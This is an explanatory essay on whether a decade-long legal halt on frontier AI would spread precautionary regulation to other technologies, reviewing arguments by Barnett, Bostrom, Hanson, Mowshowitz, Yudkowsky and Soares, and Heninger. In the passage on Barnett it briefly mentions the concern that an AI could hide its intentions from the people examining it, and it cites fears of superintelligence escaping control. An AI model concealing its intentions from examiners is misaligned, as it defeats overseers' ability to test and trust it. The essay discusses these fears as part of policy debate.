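# Would a long halt on AI spread precautionary regulation to other technologies?

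## What does it mean to say that an AI halt would spread caution to other technologies?

A long AI halt is a legally enforced stop, lasting a decade or more, on developing artificial intelligence beyond some level of capability. No country has imposed one. Supporters want it to cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. They mainly want to prevent superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far outdo humans at essentially every mental task. They fear that companies will build it before anyone knows how to control it, and that humanity could then lose its say over its future or die out.

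Some critics of an AI halt worry about its effect on other technologies. They argue that if a society forbids one powerful technology for ten or twenty years, it will end up with agencies, precedents and habits of caution that get stricter with time and slow down technology in general. Their usual example is nuclear power. American safety rules for reactors multiplied in the 1970s, construction costs rose sharply and utilities stopped ordering new plants, though economists still argue about how much of this the rules caused.

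### Four claims in one

This objection sounds like a single prediction, but it contains four:

1. A long halt would create lasting institutions and habits.
2. These would tighten over time and not loosen.
3. They would reach technologies other than frontier AI.
4. The total effect on innovation would be large.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. Governments sometimes dismantle emergency programs once the emergency is over, as Britain did when it ended food rationing in 1954. An agency can also survive for decades and grow more lenient. Or it can grow stricter every year but regulate only giant training runs, in which case the objection would be to AI policy, not to its effect on technology in general. And caution might spread but only add paperwork for some robotics firms, with no detectable effect on growth.

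The objection depends on all four claims, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives the first claim a 70% chance, and each later one 70% if those before it hold, gives the whole objection about a 24% chance. Even that could matter. If, to use made-up numbers, spreading caution cut annual growth from 2% to 1.5%, the economy after fifty years would be about 22% smaller than it would otherwise have been. A 24% chance of that is an expected loss of roughly 5% of output. A supporter of a halt who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would readily accept that loss, but a critic who puts the risk near zero would not.

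"Spread" here means the extension of restrictions from the technology first targeted to others, by law, by institutions, through shared inputs such as computer chips, or through public attitudes. It does not include the benefits that people would lose simply because better AI did not exist. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If so, a halt would hold back medicine enormously even if no new rules applied to medical laboratories. That harm would be serious, but it would not count as spread because the halt would cause it directly.

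Spread also differs from a common cause, a third factor that makes rules stricter in several fields at once. Rising wealth might do this, since richer people have more to lose, and so might a political movement hostile to big companies. An AI halt and a crackdown on gene editing could then happen in the same decade without either influencing the other. In that case, giving up the halt would not loosen the rules on gene editing, so a critic has to show that the halt contributed to the crackdown, not just that the two happened together.

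### Precaution, ratchets and dynamism

Precautionary regulation restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm. It has a weak and a strong form, and people who argue about "the precautionary principle" often mean different ones.

In its weak form, precaution means only that a lack of proof is no excuse for inaction. The best-known official wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment summit. Under that principle, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment just because they lack "full scientific certainty". A government that follows this can still weigh costs against benefits and decide to do very little.

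The strong form makes the developer prove safety. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, applies a version of it to activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature: "their proponents shall demonstrate that expected benefits outweigh potential damage to nature". The Charter adds that such activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand the possible harm. American drug law has worked in a similar way since 1938, when Congress began to require evidence of safety before a new drug could go on sale. An AI example is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would require firms to submit plans to a new federal department before developing advanced AI, and to get its final approval before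 releasing a system to the public.

Most of the worry about spread concerns the strong form of precaution, in which ignorance about a new technology counts against it. Everyone is ignorant about a technology when it is really new, so the effect on the economy could be considerable if officials learned from AI law to treat them all this way. Most officials already believe the weaker form, that they may act on incomplete evidence, so they would learn little new if they took only that from AI law.

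A regulatory ratchet is the tendency of rules to tighten after alarms and not to loosen when the alarm passes. A ban that starts severe and stays exactly as severe for thirty years may be a bad ban, but it isn't a ratchet, because it never tightened. Finding a ratchet requires comparing how readily officials add a requirement after an accident with how readily they drop it after a long quiet spell.

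Technological dynamism is the rate at which an economy produces and adopts new technology. Economists can't measure it directly, so they use stand-ins such as productivity growth, the number of new firms and the number of patents. Each has a flaw. Productivity moves with booms and recessions, the number of new firms depends on credit and the age of the population, and a patent count gives a trivial invention the same weight as a great one. This makes the claim of a large total effect the hardest of the four to test. A slowdown of half a percentage point would matter a great deal over fifty years, but ordinary fluctuations in these measures could obscure it for a decade.

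### How far the caution might travel

It helps to separate three distances, because evidence for a short journey is not evidence for a long one.

The shortest route runs from frontier AI to ordinary AI, such as translation tools, chatbots and medical software, which nobody expects to take over the world. For example, a March 2026 bill would stop the construction or upgrading of all new AI data centers in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Data centers run everyday AI as well as training the most advanced models, so the restriction would affect both. The draft text from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes an open letter that asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a 2023 model, and also a call to prohibit superintelligence. Both demands concerned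 frontier AI, but the bill uses them to justify stopping construction of all new AI data centers. The bill is still a proposal, and Sanders has his own reasons for disliking data centers, so it shows only how easily a politician can extend caution from frontier AI to ordinary AI.

A halt could also affect fields further from AI that share inputs, experts or dangers with it, such as robotics and biotechnology. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes "AI 2040: Plan A", a detailed scenario for slowing AI down that he helped write. In the scenario, the United States and China confine AI-assisted economic growth to closely monitored special zones, partly because somebody could turn the technology behind a cancer cure into a biological weapon. A drug factory or a robot plant would then come under an agreement about AI. The planners would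 have chosen this openly, for safety reasons, but it would still restrict the factory's owner.

At its broadest, caution could spread from AI to technology in general. In 2045, an official might demand proof that a new kind of battery is safe before approving it, even though the battery has nothing to do with AI, because the country has come to treat new inventions that way. Only precedent and attitude would connect the two cases. People who hold the single-dial view, on which politics can only make a society more or less permissive towards technology as a whole, think this connection is strong and perhaps unavoidable. Alexander supports slowing AI but shares some of their fear. He writes in his post that blocking technology too much can trap whole civilizations in pessimism and zero-sum thinking.

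An AI halt could also spread restrictions to other technologies even if nobody's attitude changed, because the halt would become harder to enforce without holding back computing and much else. Chips and training methods improve every year, so a dangerous model that takes a giant data center today might eventually take a few scattered machines. Alexander thinks some modest measures could slow this trend, but that a government determined to stop it altogether might have to use methods that look authoritarian, or hold back economic progress across the board.

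Spread to ordinary AI seems the most likely of the three, and spread to all technology the most expensive. A critic who shows that caution would spread to ordinary AI would still need to show that it would spread to all technology before counting the cost of that wider spread.

### What people are proposing, as of December 2026

The proposals differ enormously in length, from forever to two weeks.

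Several proposed halts have no end date. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and more than 70,000 people have signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would end only with strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development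 could continue without catastrophic risk. People would keep their access to current, safe AI applications. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI only until a regulator had written safety rules, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI. But Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale might meet that definition. The moratorium in the March data center bill also has no fixed term and would last until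 Congress passed an AI law that expressly ended it.

Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, falls in the middle. In the timeline announced with the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. This is a long halt only on superintelligence, which nobody may build for those ten years. AI below a jointly agreed ceiling keeps improving for much of that time, and Rodriguez and Cox, in their introduction to the scenario, describe an economy that still roughly doubles every year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor. Plan A also includes a Plan S, which it says might even be better and which one reader described as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. Alexander thinks the right delay is decades, not centuries, partly because he expects any agreement to break down if it goes on too long.

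Other proposals call for far shorter delays. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published soon after Plan A, suggests a temporary pause as a stopgap, or a rule that only models about nine months old may help with AI research. Amodei asks for less in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable and proposes speed limits on AI that builds better AI. He recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve the next, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

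The argument about spreading caution applies far more to the long proposals than to the ninety-day waits. Over twenty years, an inspectorate can train a generation of officials, courts can build up precedents, and people who have never known anything else can reach voting age. If a ban ends only when scientists agree and the public consents, someone also has to declare that those conditions have been met, and that person will be blamed for any mistake. Ninety days is too short for any of this to happen, and a company can still plan its next product around a wait of that length.

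The claim about lasting institutions also applies, at least partly, to Amodei's plan for short waits, because he wants the waits written into legislation that would outlast any single one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Michael Parekh, 2026) summarizes the legislation as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, but it would also bring mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both releases and internal training. This doesn't establish that those institutions would become stricter, though Amodei has already said that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait.

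## Who makes this argument, and how do others answer it?

The best-known critics of a long halt mostly argue that it would become permanent, and fewer argue that it would spread to other technologies. These claims need different evidence, though they are easy to confuse because both concern restrictions that go further than intended.

Whether a halt on AI becomes permanent is a separate question from whether it spreads to other technologies. A ban on giant training runs could last 300 years and never affect anything else. A halt could also end on schedule after ten years and leave behind a law requiring every robot maker to prove its products safe. A critic who shows that governments rarely lift bans has therefore given a reason to expect a halt to last, but not much of a reason to expect it to spread. Permanence does make spread easier, because an agency that survives for fifty years has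 more chances to take on new duties, but the critic still has to show that the agency would take them on.

### A halt that never ends

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), by Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, makes the most detailed case that a pause could become indefinite. Barnett put the chance of this at between 10% and 50%. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that delay the proliferation of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire and have no fixed, predictable end date, though they need not last forever. For example, if advanced AI would otherwise have spread around the world in 2030, open-ended rules that held it back until 2041 would qualify.

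This estimate is the chance that such restrictions come about at all. Barnett seems to think the chance that a temporary pause turns into an indefinite one is higher. The estimate also covers only AI, so accepting the full 50% doesn't commit someone to any view about batteries or gene therapy.

Barnett describes three ways a long halt on AI could happen. Governments could ban AI by law because people had come to fear it as they fear human cloning. They could announce a temporary pause and then extend it, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy grew into a complete phase-out. Or regulators could leave AI nominally legal but keep adding requirements until building it became practically impossible. Barnett thinks such requirements are part of the reason American nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

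Barnett expects a short pause to become a long one by default, mainly because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe. Many supporters of a pause worry that an AI will hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. If so, good test results won't prove that it is safe, and Barnett doubts that any company could meet a strict standard of proof even in decades. Waiting also makes restarting more frightening, because chips and methods may keep improving during a pause, and developers could then train far stronger systems almost as soon as it ended. Officials who foresee that jump may prefer to extend the pause again. By then other groups, such as workers who fear for their jobs, may also want to keep the ban.

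These are good reasons to expect a halt to last, but several of them apply only to AI. For example, the problem of proving that a system isn't lying doesn't arise for batteries. If a halt lasts because of features specific to AI, officials have less reason to treat other technologies the same way, so the AI-specific reasons are, if anything, slight evidence that precautionary regulation would not spread.

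Barnett worries about culture because of what enforcing a pause would require. He suggests, from an estimate of the human brain's computing power, that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, even an international ban that raised the cost of chips by 1,000% would lose its effect in about a decade. Training methods improve even faster. By one estimate he cites, the computing needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. Much of that progress comes from small teams and published papers, so stopping it would mean policing what people ordinarily regard as free speech. Barnett concludes, with some hesitation, that only a global police state could sustain a pause for more than a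 few decades.

Barnett thinks a surveillance regime to enforce an AI pause could damage institutions and culture long after the pause ended. He compares it to East Germany, where people still vote for socialist politicians more often than in the West. In his argument, the damage comes from the surveillance and doesn't require anyone to become more cautious about other inventions, although widespread informing would probably reduce invention too. Barnett therefore supports the claims about lasting institutions and tightening rules, but he says little about other technologies, except that enforcers would have to control chips and research.

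Barnett has since gone further and argues for speeding AI up. The case in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) is based largely on benefits to people alive today, such as faster medical progress and greater prosperity. Losing these benefits would be a direct harm of a halt, not a result of precautionary regulation spreading to other technologies.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work helped to make extinction from AI an academic subject, also fears that a halt could become permanent. In a 2023 interview with Florence Read of the British website UnHerd, he described a "permafrost" in which nobody ever develops advanced AI because it has become too stigmatized for anyone to say anything positive about it. He still wanted people to worry slightly more than they did then, but no more than that. During the permafrost, he said, humanity could go extinct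 some other way, perhaps through synthetic biology. That would require biology to keep advancing while AI stood still, which is the opposite of caution spreading from AI to other technologies.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, explains why a permanent halt could cost people alive today so much. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Suppose superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Building it still raises life expectancy if

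(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. This leaves out future generations, and it compares building superintelligence now only with never building it. When Bostrom lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk, his models often favor pausing for months or a few years once the technology is nearly ready.

The paper also lists ways a pause could go wrong, including that it "calcifies into a de facto permaban". Bostrom compares the decision-makers to a swimmer who keeps resolving to get into cold water and keeps putting it off. Delay could be endless even without weak will, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few more decades will always suit them, and by then a new group will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant country or a global body would have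 no competitor to hurry it.

The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who starts it. A leading company that slows down voluntarily will speed up again when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last much longer, especially if it grew out of a mass movement against AI rather than officials' practical judgments. Bostrom sees a particular risk of permanence in a tightly enforced global ban, because nobody could continue the work anywhere.

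Two other items on Bostrom's list come closer to the claim that regulation would spread to other technologies. Badly written rules might slow useful applications of AI without reducing the real danger. A pause might also bring a recession and general pessimism, leading people to see life as a fight over a fixed stock of resources. Such a public might well turn against other new technologies, but Bostrom does not say so. He presents the pessimism as a possibility and gives no evidence that a pause would cause it.

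Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *This Time Is Always Different* (2026) that people have often managed to block big changes in some region for a time, and that on average those regions have done badly. He writes that no committee has ever had the power to hold back a big change until it looked good and then let it through. Blocked changes typically stayed blocked, he says, until outside forces unblocked them.

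This would support the claims about lasting institutions and large costs, but Hanson names no cases, so his readers can't check the average. Drug regulation looks like a counterexample to the part about committees, because American regulators hold back each new drug until the evidence satisfies them, yet they approve dozens a year. Hanson could reply that a single drug is not a big change. That may be fair, but then there are few past cases to average.

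### A halt that widens

Hanson also gives the clearest argument for spread. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026), he starts from his estimate that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a plausible range from threefold to thirtyfold. Alexander expects a long halt to become harder to enforce because of this trend. Hanson concludes from it that a regulator who wants to control every AI above a certain level of power must watch more organizations each year, and in time more kinds of equipment.

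Most proposed halts restrict training, and Barnett's figures for chips and methods together imply that the cost of training falls a little over threefold a year. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in about six years. At Hanson's tenfold rate, which is for the cost of answering questions, the same drop would take three years. Either drop would happen well within a twenty-year halt. A treaty that covered a few companies when governments signed it could cover thousands of organizations in less than ten years.

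One answer is to regulate only the most powerful systems at any given time and let everyone else build what was forbidden a few years earlier. Hanson thinks this would fail if the rules held the leaders back, because the followers would catch up and their systems would then be among the most powerful too.

His other reason is that an AI agency might end up overseeing most computer software and hardware. He argues that there is no clear line between AI and other software, and that regulators have long tended to widen their remit slowly, even when neither the technology nor public opinion has changed. He expects AI rules to go particularly badly because regulation works best against concrete harms in stable industries, and AI rules would address vague fears in an industry that changes constantly.

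Hanson's price argument is stronger than his agency argument because it doesn't rely on ambition or bad faith. Even a regulator who wanted to stay narrow would have to regulate more widely to keep the halt working. But the argument applies only to computing, and doesn't imply that AI inspectors would take an interest in vaccines or bridges. Almost every industry uses software, so an agency with power over most software could still slow the whole economy, but it would do so by restricting something those industries share, not through a general distrust of new things.

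In earlier writing, Hanson himself argued that preventing lasting social change for centuries would require far more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war or pandemics. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* collects this and his other criticisms of a proposal that humanity spend a very long time thinking before it takes irreversible steps. Supporters of a halt would count superintelligence among the exceptional dangers, but Hanson wouldn't. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants and thinks people should no more expect AIs to kill them than expect their grandchildren to.

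### The single-dial view

A critic who argues that a long halt on AI would spread precautionary regulation to vaccines and bridges needs something like the single-dial view. The fullest statement of that view comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who only half believes it. In 2023 he was trying to understand why the economist Tyler Cowen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, both of whom he admires, were making what he considered strangely bad arguments about AI risk. He guessed that they were thinking more about the political effect of their words than about AI.

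In his reconstruction, a society has one dial that sets how much human activity it allows, from AI to energy to housing. Turning it up brings growth along with accidents and disruption, while turning it down brings safety and stagnation. Ideally, society would turn it up for nearly everything and make a careful exception for technologies that could kill everyone, but the political process can't produce a policy that subtle. People who campaign for the exception will only turn the whole dial down. The resulting AI rules will protect established companies and hinder useful products without preventing the catastrophe, and houses and power plants will also become harder to build. Anyone who believes this should praise progress loudly in public and discuss extinction only in private, if at all.

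If the view is right, precaution about AI is certain to spread to other technologies, because the level of caution was never set separately for AI. Mowshowitz's main example is the Covid pandemic, when people mostly argued about whether to have more or fewer restrictions, and seldom about which ones. In March 2020 Hanson proposed letting small groups deliberately infect themselves in isolation, to spread out the harm. Cowen objected that in practice this would amount to letting the virus spread unchecked, since only very blunt messages get through in politics.

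That exchange shows that Cowen has held something like the single-dial view, at least about a pandemic. His writing on AI is less clear. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology this radical, and that refusing it would not preserve the present, because the calm decades Americans have enjoyed are ending anyway. He also doubts that international cooperation on AI is possible. He comes closest to the single-dial view when he asks what kind of civilization lacks the confidence to face more intelligence, and suggests that such a society might perish with or without AI. But on that account, a society refuses AI because its confidence is already low, which makes low confidence a common cause.

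Cowen also says that he supports constructive work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, and that he has funded some of it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all talk of AI risk turns down the dial, though private grants would fit Mowshowitz's theory. According to a podcast summary in Cowen's blog post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he complained that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. This is an objection to the halt itself, and someone could hold it without expecting a halt to affect other technologies.

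Andreessen comes closer to making this argument. His October 2023 manifesto describes a six-decade campaign "against technology and against life", as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). He says it has gone by names including existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and the Precautionary Principle. If a single movement is responsible for all of these, winning a halt on AI might encourage it to target another technology. But the movement would again be a common cause of both the halt and the restrictions on other technologies, and it would presumably keep opposing nuclear power whether or not it won on AI.

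An essay that Andreessen wrote a few months earlier for a16z, the investment firm he co-founded, does contain a theory of how restrictions grow. He writes that the slippery slope in speech restrictions is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". Once social media companies had a system for removing the worst content, he argues, officials and activists demanded that it remove more and more, and the same people are now making those demands about AI output. This describes restrictions spreading from social media to AI, not from AI to other technologies. The same essay warns that established firms exploit sincere reformers, as he thinks the big banks did after the 2008 financial crisis. That would explain why AI rules might be bad or hard to repeal, but not why they would spread to other technologies.

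Neither man states the view in these texts as fully as Mowshowitz does. Mowshowitz could still be right about them, since people who thought nuance was useless in public would be unlikely to publish a nuanced account of why they avoid it. But that also makes his claim difficult to confirm from their writing. The single-dial view should be judged by evidence about how societies behave rather than by whether these two believe it.

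Mowshowitz himself thinks the dial exists to some degree. If he controlled it, he would turn it up about as far as it would go, even at some extra risk from AI, because he expects a prosperous and hopeful society to make better decisions about AI than a poor and frightened one. But he noticed that even Covid policy grew more discriminating with time, for instance about masks and outdoor gatherings, and he credits people who insisted on details. One of his readers went further, arguing that the public could have understood a more complicated message and that officials turned Covid into a single dial by assuming otherwise. They first told people that masks don't work, when they could have said that hospitals needed the few available masks more.

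Mowshowitz proposed several bargains between people who worry about extinction from AI and enthusiasts for progress. In the main one, the worriers would campaign for faster progress in housing, energy, medicine and everyday AI, and the enthusiasts would put more effort there too and stop using bad arguments to dismiss extinction risk. If regulation of all technologies loosens and tightens together, as the strict single-dial view holds, this bargain can't give the worriers what they want, because their campaign for faster building permits would speed up AI along with everything else. The bargain makes sense only if societies can, with effort, treat one technology differently.

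### Can AI be the one exception?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's campaign for a global ban, think that societies can and should halt AI without placing similar restrictions on other technologies. They believe that governments already restrict technology far too much. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that American drug regulators kill far more people by delaying good drugs than they save by stopping bad ones. They also think that heavy regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear industry, and they mock states that require an exam to style hair. They argue that it would be tragic and absurd if humanity held back medicine, housing and energy but failed to stop one of the rare technologies that would kill everyone.

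Yudkowsky and Soares want a narrow ban. Chatbots and self-driving cars could stay, and medical AI could get an exemption if it had proper oversight and did not become dangerously general. The better inspectors can tell that a chip isn't training a more capable AI, the more other uses they can allow. For people who fear that a ban would slow the world down, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest speeding up progress in other areas, for example by building more nuclear plants.

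This answers the charge that they hate technology, but their wishes will not bind officials running a ban thirty years from now. Their own examples should worry them, because a country that can end up licensing hair stylists can presumably end up licensing harmless software. However, that overregulation arose without an AI halt, so critics can't assume that refusing one would prevent more of it.

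Many others make the same exception. *We're Not Ready*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a strong presumption that scientific progress is good and that people exaggerate its dangers. But it calls AI a big exception, and estimates a 10% to 90% chance that misaligned AI, or something about as bad, ends up running the world if developers build AI relatively soon and the way they do today.

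Scott Alexander acknowledges the obvious objection to making an exception for AI. In his post on Plan A for Astral Codex Ten, he writes that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets, and that everyone who obstructs a technology thinks their own case is justified, so a rule against unjustified obstruction restrains nobody. Hanson makes the same complaint in his title, *This Time Is Always Different*. This is a reason to doubt that AI deserves an exception, but whether politicians would extend the exception to other technologies is a separate question. Someone could think AI deserves one and still fear that they would extend it, or think it doesn't and have no such fear.

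Alexander argues that if powerful AI is as close as he thinks, even a carefully managed path would bring far more growth than enthusiasts expect from racing ahead. He imagines offering Cowen triple-digit annual growth in the 2030s, where Cowen might hope for double digits, and offering Andreessen a cure for cancer by 2035 instead of 2050. A society that rich would have little reason to fall into the pessimism Alexander fears. This argument defends Plan A, under which AI keeps improving for years, but not a halt that freezes AI at today's level, which would bring no such boom. Alexander never claims that halting AI alone would stop all progress, and he supports the claim about large costs more than the claim about spread.

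*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* (2026), a post on the same effective altruism forum, objects to the exception for a different reason. It argues that as AI comes to drive more of the economy, stopping it will become more like stopping technology as a whole. It compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, when electricity was technically one invention among many. On this view, a narrow halt on AI would eventually amount to a broad slowdown, even if regulators never restricted any other technology.

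One commenter replied that if AI stopped getting smarter in 2027, growth would still accelerate to more than 5% a year, as people worked out how to use the existing systems in robots. Another was very skeptical, and pointed out that many pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips. Robots need those chips too, partly because developers train them in computer simulations. The limits would therefore slow robotics, though less than chatbots, because a lack of data holds robotics back more than a lack of computing power does. Growth lost because AI stopped getting smarter would be a direct effect of the halt, but a robot maker's inability to buy chips would be an example of the halt spreading to another technology.

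### Would the rest of society carry on?

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the likely course of AI, accepts much of the critics' account but rejects their conclusion. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) begins with a thought experiment in which someone in 1978 learns that no new nuclear plants will be built in the United States until 2023. Nuclear power was then seen as the energy source of the future, so they might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian police state. Instead, regulators kept tightening the rules until new plants were uneconomical, and innovation continued in other industries.

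Heninger admits that the dates are a little unfair, because one reactor begun in 1973 opened in 2016. He also thinks that nuclear regulation probably slowed American growth. But he considers it normal for lasting rules on a frightening technology to tighten, slowing and then stopping it, while everything else goes on. He therefore denies that such rules need to spread to other technologies.

Heninger was replying partly to Alexander, who in 2023 estimated about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world. Alexander thought that a world without AI had a more than 50% chance of ending up dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century, mainly because of engineered diseases, economic stagnation, falling birth rates and rising authoritarianism. Heninger takes all of these risks seriously but thinks the chance of disaster from them is far below 50%. Alexander also expected AI to solve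 most of these problems, so they would result from the absence of AI rather than from a ban making people more cautious about other technologies.

Heninger doubts the need for a police state, too. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities with unusual concentrations of talent and money, and that when regulation destroys one of these clusters, it typically doesn't move abroad. Preventing an invention is therefore much easier than preventing people from copying it. He also expects progress in AI methods to slow dramatically during a long pause, as researchers and investors leave for other fields. If he's right about this, the decline in costs that Barnett and Hanson rely on would be slower under a halt than it has been during a boom, and regulators would have less need to expand their controls. Better chips would still lower costs, though, and nobody has tested how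 fast AI methods improve after investors leave.

Nuclear power is also weaker evidence against spread than it first appears. Economic growth continued after the 1970s, which rules out a collapse, but officials could still have learned habits from regulating nuclear power that slowed growth by half a percentage point. Heninger answers people who expect dystopia well, but his answer to people who expect a mild, general slowdown is much less complete. Most of his examples are also, as he acknowledges, pauses of around fifty years, so they can't support confidence about a halt that lasts for centuries.

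Supporters of a halt can also make the opposite mistake and assume that standing still does no harm. The writer Louis Anslow calls this the safe stasis fallacy. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post that takes up his idea, gives nuclear power as the obvious example. Demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying reactors meant burning more coal, even though opponents of nuclear power weren't campaigning for that. Likewise, halting AI today would leave disinformation and pressure on jobs in place, without the productivity gains that might have paid for a remedy. The post concludes that both paths carry risks, not that progress is safer, and adds that one can accept this and still want to shut down AI development.

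Readers of the post disputed the comparison. One, who had worked on regulation in both industries, thought that public hostility helped make nuclear power so safe, and that governments can control reactors through means such as licenses and materials, which they may not be able to do with AI. Another feared that the argument would excuse any harmful product whose makers promise a better version later, as oil companies do with biofuels. This reader also pointed out that nuclear power would have replaced something dirtier, whereas AI art replaces human artists, who were doing no harm. The strongest parallel with the coal story is substitution. If governments stopped frontier AI, people would rely more on the models they already had, so the harm from a halt would depend a good deal on how dangerous those models are.

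## Why might safety rules tighten more easily than they loosen?

Barnett and Heninger both expect the rules on a frightening technology to tighten over time. Writers on regulation have proposed several reasons for this, and most would apply to any safety agency, whether it oversees reactors, drugs or AI training runs.

### Blame for accidents, little credit for savings

If an official approves a drug that kills fifty people, newspapers will name him or her. If the official delays a drug that would have saved five thousand, those people die of an ordinary disease, and hardly anyone connects their deaths with the delay. Crawford (2021), a writer on the history of technology, describes the same imbalance in nuclear power when summarizing a book by the engineer Jack Devanney. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, get no credit for approving a plant,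 but they "own any problems". Crawford adds that most of them like nuclear power, so the argument doesn't depend on officials being hostile to the technology.

A regulator who is blamed more for accidents than credited for savings may keep a rule that society would be better off without. As an invented example, suppose a safety rule costs $50 million a year, and repealing it would add a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 billion accident, an expected loss of $10 million. Society would gain $40 million a year from repeal. But the regulator gets only 5% of the credit for the savings, worth $2.5 million a year, and all of the blame for accidents, worth an expected $10 million a year, so the regulator keeps the rule.

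With those percentages, the regulator will keep any rule that costs less than twenty times the harm it prevents. The decision changes if the regulator gets more than 20% of the credit or less than 25% of the blame, if the yearly chance of an accident is below 1 in 4,000, or if the rule costs more than $200 million.

So far the example explains why rules might be too strict, but not why they would keep getting stricter, since this regulator would impose every such rule on the first day and then stop. A ratchet requires something more, such as people blaming officials more for removing a rule than for never having written it. That is plausible, because psychologists have often found that people judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act.

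Suppose the rule doesn't exist yet, and the regulator would get only 20% of the blame for an accident it would have prevented. That blame is worth $2 million, less than the $2.5 million of credit for sparing the industry the expense, so the regulator doesn't write the rule. Then an accident abroad convinces everyone that the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 500. The blame is now worth $4 million, so the regulator writes the rule. Ten years later, engineers show that the original estimate was right. But repeal would now expose the regulator to the full $10 million of blame, so the rule stays. Each scare can therefore add a rule that remains even after the risk turns out to be lower than feared.

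### What a crisis leaves behind

The economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet for government as a whole in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. In a war or a depression, the public demands action and the government takes new powers. When the crisis ends, the government gives up many of these powers but not all. Some agencies survive, courts have approved things they would once have struck down, and people have grown used to a more active state. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to fight Germany, and President Franklin Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close every bank in the United States.

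Higgs expected a partial retreat after each crisis, so the end of British food rationing doesn't refute his theory. But this makes the theory hard to test, because some trace of a crisis nearly always survives. Governments may also have grown for other reasons. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still ended up with a larger government, relative to its economy, than the United States.

A long AI halt would differ from Higgs's cases because everyone can see when a war has ended. The danger from superintelligence would remain even after twenty years without a disaster, so the retreat that Higgs expected might never begin.

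### Rules with defenders and nobody to remove them

Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it. If the rule is repealed, a firm that has spent $1 billion on extra shielding can't get the money back, but a new rival could build for $1 billion less. Devanney asserts in *ALARA* that established nuclear firms embrace strict regulation because it protects them, but he offers no evidence.

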